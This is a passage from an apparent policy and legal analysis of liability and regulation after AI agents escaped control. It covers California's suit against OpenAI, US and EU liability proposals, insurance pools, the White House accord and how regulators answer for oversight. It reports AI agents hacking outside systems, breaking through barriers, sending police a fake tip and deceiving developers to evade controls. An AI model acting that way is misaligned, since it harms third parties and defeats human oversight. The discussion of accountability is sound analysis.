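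The second theory, public nuisance, is less certain. California has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. It argues that the next escape could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company harms that company and not the public. The other incidents matter a lot because 80 losses of control look more like a continuing danger to everyone than one attack does.

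California is asking for an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, and civil penalties. The consumer law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, a very small sum for the company. But in 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing for pelvic mesh implants.

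None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The injunction is probably the most important part of the case. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it monitors its tests and punish the company for disobeying. Before any ruling, the state can demand documents and question staff under oath. Those powers are much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything in OpenAI's published principles.

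OpenAI did not immediately respond to TheWrap's request for comment on the suit, but its response to an earlier case may show how it will defend itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute and the same consumer law. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI pointed to its technical report, its slowdown in development and the model it had held back. These steps, all taken after the attack, may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI was careless beforehand.

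Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the case has barely begun and the allegations remain unproven. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and named Altman personally. Florida wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

### Two bills for the same gap

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired the Senate hearing at which Ohm and Painter spoke. Ohm thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil claims, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The hearing ended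 without agreement on next steps.

The next day, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act the following week.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Hacking by AI agents | Harm that developers' AI agents cause |
| When a developer is liable | It knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place | The agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
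| How it would work | Criminal charges, civil liability, and suits by federal and state attorneys general to block hacking | Easier lawsuits by third parties |

Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly, passes an outside audit and installs good monitoring. The agent still finds an unknown flaw and shuts down a hospital's computers, causing $300 million in harm. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer would probably owe nothing, because its safeguards were reasonable. Under Trahan's draft, it would have to pay, and the hospital's lawyers would avoid a long argument about what counts as reasonable care for a technology that changes every few months.

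If the developer had instead ignored obvious warnings and then caught the agent just before it did damage, Trahan's draft would leave little to sue over. Under the Senate bill, an attorney general could still ask a court to intervene because, according to MeriTalk, the bill covers attempted hacking as well as completed offences. The two proposals would work better together than either would alone.

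The Senate bill's criminal provisions are the most debatable part. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that under the plan Hawley described in late September, prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crime and failed to create reasonable safeguards. The bill he announced days later also covers developers that had reason to know. Murphy says executives could go to prison. Having reason to know of a danger is close to ordinary negligence, an unusually low standard for imprisonment, and the standard could apply to an engineer who misjudged a new model in good faith. Fear of prosecution might also discourage staff from writing down their worries. Limiting prison to executives who knowingly ignored a danger would keep most of the deterrent and avoid much of this problem.

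The bill also covers operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so courts would need to decide whose recklessness counts. Hawley himself describes the user as the reckless party, which makes more sense.

Senator Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act of 2025, written with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that his bills would set back American AI and the economy. According to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would add strict liability, and claimants would not have to show that a better design existed if the one at issue was "manifestly unreasonable".

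A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user, even if they took "all reasonable care". Neither chamber had passed it when National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* described it. The bill would protect users, but escaped agents mostly harm strangers.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. EU countries have to write the new rules into their own law.

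A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness. Two changes should help her against an AI company. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect, or that it caused the damage, would be excessively difficult, the court can presume either one once she shows that it is likely, and the company must then rebut the presumption.

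The manufacturer is also responsible for defects that appear after sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. This rule suits AI models, which developers revise constantly. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective.

The directive leaves out many of the losses that escaped agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. A company can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. Developers of models with unprecedented abilities are likely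 to try this defence often.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Businesses could have used it too. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an agent therefore has to rely on national negligence law, which varies by country.

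### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

The contract between a developer and its business customers can affect who pays for harm as much as the liability rules do. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Commercial software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes, often to about a year's fees.

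Suppose a clinic pays $200,000 a year for an agent, under a contract that limits what it can recover from the developer to that amount. The agent wipes a laboratory's records and causes $20 million in damage. The laboratory never signed the contract, so it can sue both the clinic and the developer. If it collects from the clinic, the clinic can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If the clinic also promised to cover any claims against the developer, the developer can recover what it pays the laboratory from the clinic, even if a court finds the developer liable. A small clinic might go bankrupt first, which would leave some of the cost with the developer or the laboratory.

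General legal principles already put a lot of responsibility on the customer who uses an AI system. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a grieving passenger who had relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was fair, since Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and could have checked what it told people.

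Making a customer pay for behaviour that comes from training is much less fair, because only the developer can change that behaviour. Liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The clinic decides which records the agent can reach, so it should pay if it gave the agent needless access, but it can do little about a model that has learned to break through barriers when a task is hard.

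Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, and the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The EU's product directive already bars companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person, though it leaves businesses fairly free to divide the cost among themselves.

### When the harm is larger than the company

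No contract or court can make a developer pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so it faces an expected cost of only $1 billion. Liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the other $9 billion in expected harm.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts collect the missing $9 billion after smaller accidents that show the same danger, since they can't collect it after a catastrophe. If the project has a 5% chance of causing such an accident, the court would charge $9 billion divided by 0.05, or $180 billion, in punitive damages on top of compensation for the actual harm. A 5% chance of paying $180 billion has an expected cost of $9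 billion, equal to the missing amount, so the company would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

The calculation depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. With the rest of the example unchanged, the award varies like this:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected cost the company already faces | Punitive damages after a near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $18 billion |
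| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $180 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1.8 trillion |

A jury would have to choose among these rows after hearing experts who disagree by a factor of ten or more. The remedy fails in the last row, where the danger is greatest, because the award exceeds the company's whole value.

American constitutional law is an even bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near-miss caused $100 million in damage, the limit would be around $900 million. A 5% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $45 million, which is 0.5% of the missing $9 billion. The Court later ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and Weil's proposal would punish the company for harm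 nobody has suffered. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would have to drop. He would probably need a new statute, and even that might not survive a constitutional challenge.

Punishing near-misses so heavily would also give companies a strong motive to hide them. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, but an escape that harmed only the developer's own computers might never become public. A company could learn to prevent the accidents that look like warnings without making a catastrophe less likely, and a catastrophe might come without a near-miss first.

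Even so, Weil is right about where the incentive is missing, and a weaker version of his idea could still work. Regulators could fine companies much smaller sums based on how dangerous an incident might have been, with a large discount for reporting it promptly. Most places already punish drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they hit anyone.

### Insurance and compensation pools

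Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the problem by securing the money before an accident. A developer would have to buy, say, $50 billion of cover before training a frontier model. The insurer would charge careless companies more and could refuse to renew a policy after an incident, as fire insurers do for buildings without sprinklers.

Insurers set prices from past losses, though, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. They also prefer risks that are independent of one another, as with car crashes, but a fault in one model could cause losses in thousands of businesses on the same day. A state that required more cover than any insurer would sell would in effect ban the training, and legislators should decide whether they intend that. Even $50 billion is only 0.5% of the $10 trillion in the example.

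The best-known alternative comes from nuclear power, and it came up at an October panel in Washington on rogue agents (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of each large American reactor site to carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm above that, and the operators owe nothing more.

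A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. If five companies shared the cost of an accident equally, each would pay for a fifth of the damage its rivals caused, so each would want to know how the others ran their tests and might press a careless rival to stop. But each would also pay for only a fifth of the damage from its own accidents, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. The pool could correct for this by making the company at fault pay first and charging riskier members more.

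The cap is harder to defend. Congress limited nuclear liability because private companies would not build reactors without protection, but AI developers have raised enormous sums without it. Capping their liability would subsidize their risk-taking. An AI pool could operate without a cap, with each company paying whatever it can after the common fund runs out.

Neither insurance nor a pool could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the economy funding the payouts. They are better suited to an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals or banks, which would still be serious and seems much more likely.

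### Whether lawsuits can replace new rules

The Trump administration favors relying on liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. According to Stanciuc, he and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

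The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

One reason to favour liability over regulation is that a company such as OpenAI understands its models better than any official does. If Congress had written a rule in 2024, it might have covered chatbots but missed swarms of agents. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to act on what it knows before regulators catch up. Liability also has some advantage in running costs, because courts act only when something goes wrong, although a single case with thousands of victims can take a decade.

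Companies' limited ability to pay is a strong reason not to rely on liability alone. The company in the example faces a tenth of the expected cost of its project, and a smaller company would face less. After the worst outcome, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

Victims are also likely to have trouble suing. In May 2026 an attack forced the software registry RubyGems to suspend new signups, and independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents only later. A business that never learns whose agents broke in can't sue anybody. Even a business that traces an attack to an open model may not be able to prove who was at fault if several companies have modified that model.

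The administration has a stronger case for accidents small enough for a company to pay for and obvious enough to trace. A developer whose agents keep crashing shops' websites would soon find that better monitoring costs less than the claims. But this works only if the developer is liable, which is doubtful under existing law. The hacking statute requires intent, courts are often unwilling to compensate purely financial loss, and product liability may not cover a model still in testing. Anyone who wants lawsuits to replace regulation should therefore support a bill such as Trahan's.

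Liability and rules also reinforce each other. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself. A duty to keep logs and report incidents gives victims the evidence they need to sue.

The White House already seems to accept part of this. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. This was much like a regulation, because it demanded particular conduct before any court had found anyone liable, but there was no statute to enforce it.

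## What governments answer for

Congress has not passed a statute that would let the White House enforce its October demand for incident reports, and legislators have to answer for such gaps. A state that allows a dangerous private activity has duties to the people that activity might hurt. Xenos's *Asserting the right to life* bases these duties on the state's power to regulate every activity within its borders, which can make it indirectly responsible for any of them. The company running the activity is still responsible too.

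### The duty to regulate dangerous activities

In April 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried part of the slum next to it. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of a man named Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier that the tip could explode. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of negligence but gave them only tiny fines, which it suspended.

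In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to refrain from taking life unlawfully and to take appropriate steps to protect it. The duty to protect life covers any activity that could endanger it, "whether public or not", according to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. It applies even more strongly to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature.

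E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey* explains that the state's main task is to set up laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. The judges wanted rules that covered licensing, operation, security and supervision, and required everyone involved to take practical precautions. Turkey argued that Öneryıldız had built his home illegally. The Court replied that the authorities had tolerated the slum for years and taxed its residents.

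*Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) is a closer match for a private AI laboratory than the ruling on the tip, which the city controlled. The Court held that Italy had failed to protect people near Naples from decades of illegal waste dumping by private parties. Scientific uncertainty about how the pollution had affected each person's health did not excuse that failure. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend inaction on AI just by saying that experts disagree about the risk.

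A government would have other defences. The Court looks for a serious and genuine risk, and it does not expect states to do the impossible or tell them exactly how to spend their money. A government could reply that escaped agents have so far broken into computers but have not killed anyone. The duty probably requires some working system of oversight for frontier AI, but it is hard to derive a ban or any particular licence from it.

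In *Öneryıldız*, the judges observed that public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to explain a fatal accident. With frontier AI, by contrast, the developer has most of the evidence and the government has to ask for it. A state that takes its duty seriously would therefore start by giving itself a legal right to that evidence.

### Immunity for policy decisions in the United States

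The Convention binds 46 European countries, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. American law gives people much less help if their government fails to regulate. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but it exempts discretionary decisions. Courts ask whether the official had a choice to make and whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. If both are true, the government is immune even if the official chose badly.

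US law broadly protects the federal government from liability for officials' discretionary decisions. In 1947, fertiliser made under a government programme exploded on ships in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the victims could not recover damages, because officials had used their discretion in planning how to make and ship the fertiliser. In 1984 the Court applied the same protection to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had chosen to spot-check aircraft designs instead of inspecting everything.

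In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court held that the immunity does not apply when officials ignore a mandatory rule, because they have no discretion to do so. The family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that an agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required, and the Court let that claim proceed.

When a legislature requires less of its regulators, people have fewer grounds to sue them. If Congress never tells an agency to examine frontier AI models, no official can be negligent for not examining them.

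A good argument for the immunity is that judges are badly placed to decide how an agency should divide its budget. But the immunity protects the government only from paying damages. An official who was warned about a danger and had the power to reduce it can still deserve blame.

### Britain's institute without powers

Britain is a party to the Convention, but Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has found serious gaps in British law. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026, existing laws mostly apply when someone uses an AI system, so they place the burden on users rather than on the companies that design the systems. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block it if the risk is unacceptable.

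The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or order a company to delay release. Developers work with it voluntarily, and it can tell them about any dangerous abilities it finds. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute access to models before release, five months after promising to at a summit in England.

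When access is voluntary, engineers may speak more openly to a testing body that cannot punish them, and the institute could start work without waiting for Parliament. But a company with something to hide can refuse access.

The committee's proposals are far-reaching. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it wants Parliament to:

- require developers of powerful models to submit them to the institute for testing
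- create a single AI regulator that could stop a launch or order a product off the market
- require approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI, that may be able to evade human control.

The last proposal is the only one that directly addresses the building of AGI. It would be the hardest to apply, because officials would have to judge a system before it was trained, based on the company's plans, computing budget and earlier models.

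Others doubt that Britain needs so much new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and law. That objection makes sense for hospital software but is weaker for frontier training, where a few companies do similar work and a regulator would need much the same expertise for all of them.

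More powers alone would not be enough. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, that none is dedicated to it, and that regulators told a parliamentary committee they also needed money and closer cooperation. Westminster Brief records that when an MP suggested that relying on voluntary commitments was inadequate, a minister answered that existing rules cover AI at the point of use and that new powers would let the government regulate more chatbots. Neither measure covers the training of AI models.

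### What the binding laws require

Some governments have gone further and passed laws that bind frontier developers. The table compares three of these laws. It leaves out Illinois's SB 315 and the laws California added in September 2026.

| Law | Main duties | When they apply | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Document the model. For the most capable models, also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
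| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | The state attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

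Penalties are much larger in Europe than in California. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion in Europe. In California it could owe $1 million for a violation, which is less than eleven minutes of its revenue. It could break the Californian rule many times before the fines mattered to it, though it might lose customers after a public finding that it had ignored its own safety policy.

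All three laws leave much of the content to the developer. California and New York require a company to write its own safety framework and follow it. An attorney general can then enforce what was once a voluntary promise, but this also gives the company a reason to promise less. That may be why OpenAI's framework for complying with these laws is weaker than its voluntary one.

The definitions matter just as much. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack met neither description.

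### Whether an official can stop a training run

None of the three laws clearly lets an official halt a training run before any harm occurs.

The EU comes closest to having the power to control how AGI is developed. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request measures to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn, and fine a company that does not comply. Some duties to assess risk can begin during training if the company will later sell the model in Europe. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the strongest powers concern sales. A company training a model in Texas only for its own use could therefore ignore the threat of a European sales ban.

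SB 53 relies on publication, reporting and fines. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban before the law took effect. Even the original version covered releasing a model but not training one.

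Courts are a slower route. California is asking a judge for an injunction against OpenAI, and such an order could in principle restrict training. But the state sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a frontier training run can finish in less time.

Governments lack the power to order a halt when the evidence is alarming and a company's chief executive disagrees. At present, officials have to hope that the company's board acts. There are reasonable worries about giving them this power. A cautious official may halt useful work because nobody will blame her for the medicine it would have produced, and a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026 faster than any agency could have, but those companies wanted to stop.

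### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

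The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. On 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates for these layers. CNA (2026) listed the dates from a White House statement.

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to do by 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
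|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they stay within limits | Announce a process for introducing them | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one | |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance |

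This structure is sensible and resembles how banks and listed companies check their accounts. In July, OpenAI lacked the internal controls that prevent models from entering outside systems. The dates improve on the original text because anyone can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

Oddly, though, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to have any minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have little to measure against. The standards are internal, so a company could pass an audit by setting itself easy ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the value of the audits will depend largely on how demanding those are.

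The auditors report their findings to the board committee. The terms that Mascellino and CNA describe do not require a company to share those findings with the government or the public. The committee is what Bovens calls a forum, a body to which the company's managers answer, but the company itself answers to no outside forum.

The accord has no legal force either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls it "nonbinding", and Trump calls it "morally binding". Still, a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue companies that deceive consumers. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order. It could not use this power against a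 company for openly withdrawing from the accord, because that would not deceive consumers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The other leaders are the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), a sympathetic account, the group will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and recommend better responses, including ones that use the agencies' existing powers.

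The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They are due in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

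By then its leaders had warned companies about late reporting. One of the first cases involved Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected, repair their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

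Clayton rejects the excuse that an agent acted on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. He also said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". Unlike a police officer, however, the Force has no laws to enforce under the accord, so it cannot charge a company that reports late. It can embarrass the company or refer the matter to an agency that has its own powers.

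### The administration's case and the senators' reply

Officials have several arguments for this approach. Clayton says consumer protection law, product liability and the Justice Department can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement can handle people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Companies can also adopt a voluntary accord in weeks, while Congress might take years to pass a law that the technology has already made outdated. The accord itself states that legislators may eventually want to write its terms into law.

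Speed is the best of these arguments. Every signatory is supposed to have an outside auditor within about three months of the signing, which a federal statute could hardly have achieved. But speed justifies only starting with the accord, not relying on it alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that two men close to the negotiations read the accord in opposite ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

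Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility. They do, but that doesn't reduce the government's responsibility. If a bus company hires a drunk driver and he crashes, the company is to blame, and so is the inspector who knew about his drinking and renewed the company's permit.

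The argument about China is the replaceability defence made by a country instead of a company. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. He may be right, but a government that uses this defence has the same duty as a company to seek an agreement with its rival.

Clayton also compares AI with aviation, where he says the country promoted the industry and safety together. The history supports stronger rules than he seems to want. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 promoted flying but also required federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Congress later decided that one agency should not do both jobs, and in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, it removed promoting the industry from the FAA's mission. Trump has given the Force both jobs, asking it to keep America in the lead and to protect the public.

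Krishnan reports that at the Senate hearing on 30 September, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the accord as unenforceable because companies could choose to stop being "morally bound". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure and asked Congress to move faster. The hearing's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wants liability instead. Blumenthal's objection seems to rule out treating the accord as a replacement for law. A promise that a company can freely drop works best when the company has no strong reason to drop it, and a race to build AGI would create one.

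The senators are also responsible. They can criticise the White House for not turning the accord into law, but Congress has the power to enact all four of its layers. The federal government is responsible for the gap this leaves in the law, and it has taken on more responsibility by trying to stop the states from filling it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

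### Warning another government

An escaped AI agent can cross a border in seconds, so a state's duties extend to people abroad. Axios reported that after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese power company during a test. China might take the intrusion for an attack by the American military, and a prompt call explaining what had happened could stop it from retaliating. But China would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing.

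A government also cannot make the call until the company has noticed the incident and reported it. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so American officials could not have warned anybody in that time. The channel's usefulness therefore depends partly on domestic reporting rules.

Governments also have to answer when others call in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments went further after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Within months they agreed a convention that obliges states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Such accidents are hard to hide because neighbouring countries can detect the radiation. An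 AI company's loss of control may leave no comparable trace, so a similar treaty for AI would depend more on honesty.

The dialogue does not let either government inspect the other's laboratories or stop a training run there. If each government cites the other as its reason not to slow down, they could use the dialogue to test whether that is the real reason.

### Who holds the regulators to account

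Regulators can fail because they do not understand the technology, know only what developers tell them, or decide not to act, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

Lack of expertise is the easiest problem to fix, given enough money. Khaleej Times notes that Clayton has no background in technology, but he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and knowing how to investigate an uncooperative company is useful. He can hire engineers for the technical work. Who advises the government in the meantime matters more. Jensen Huang advises Trump on AI and runs Nvidia, which sells the chips and signed the accord. His advice may be excellent, but officials need technical advice from people with no financial stake in their decisions.

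Dependence on developers is harder to escape. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight control software involved in both crashes. The FAA had plenty of aviation experts and the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but it lacked an independent view of the facts.

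An AI regulator would start from a weaker position, because the developer can change the model every few weeks and owns the computers that hold the records. The AI Office can demand information and fine a company that withholds it or answers misleadingly, while the British institute can only ask for it. If a regulator relies on a company's account that it has no means of checking, it shares the blame if the account is false, unless it told the legislature that it lacked those means.

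Inaction is the hardest government failure to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Courts are more willing to review inaction when a statute tells the agency what to consider. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars for reasons unrelated to the Clean Air Act. The agency had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, or explain on scientific grounds why it could not. No comparable federal statute requires an official to decide whether a frontier training run endangers the public, so a court has no refusal to review.

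That leaves political accountability. According to Townhall, the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They can dismiss its leaders, but they are unlikely to punish anyone for following a policy they chose themselves. Congress is the better forum, as long as its members know what to ask. It can summon Clayton, question him under oath and cut his budget.

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned a minister and harshly criticised the law. The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam and colleagues. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. A committee can question and criticise ministers, but it cannot make them legislate or fine them for replying late. Voters can remove them, but elections are decided on many issues and may come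 long after the training run.

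## The argument that society is not ready

People warn that society is not ready for AGI largely because legislators and voters usually work more slowly than AI developers. The best-known warning came from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, who resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready and that "the world is also not ready", a phrase Futurism used as a headline. OpenAI broke up his team at the same time and moved its members to other groups.

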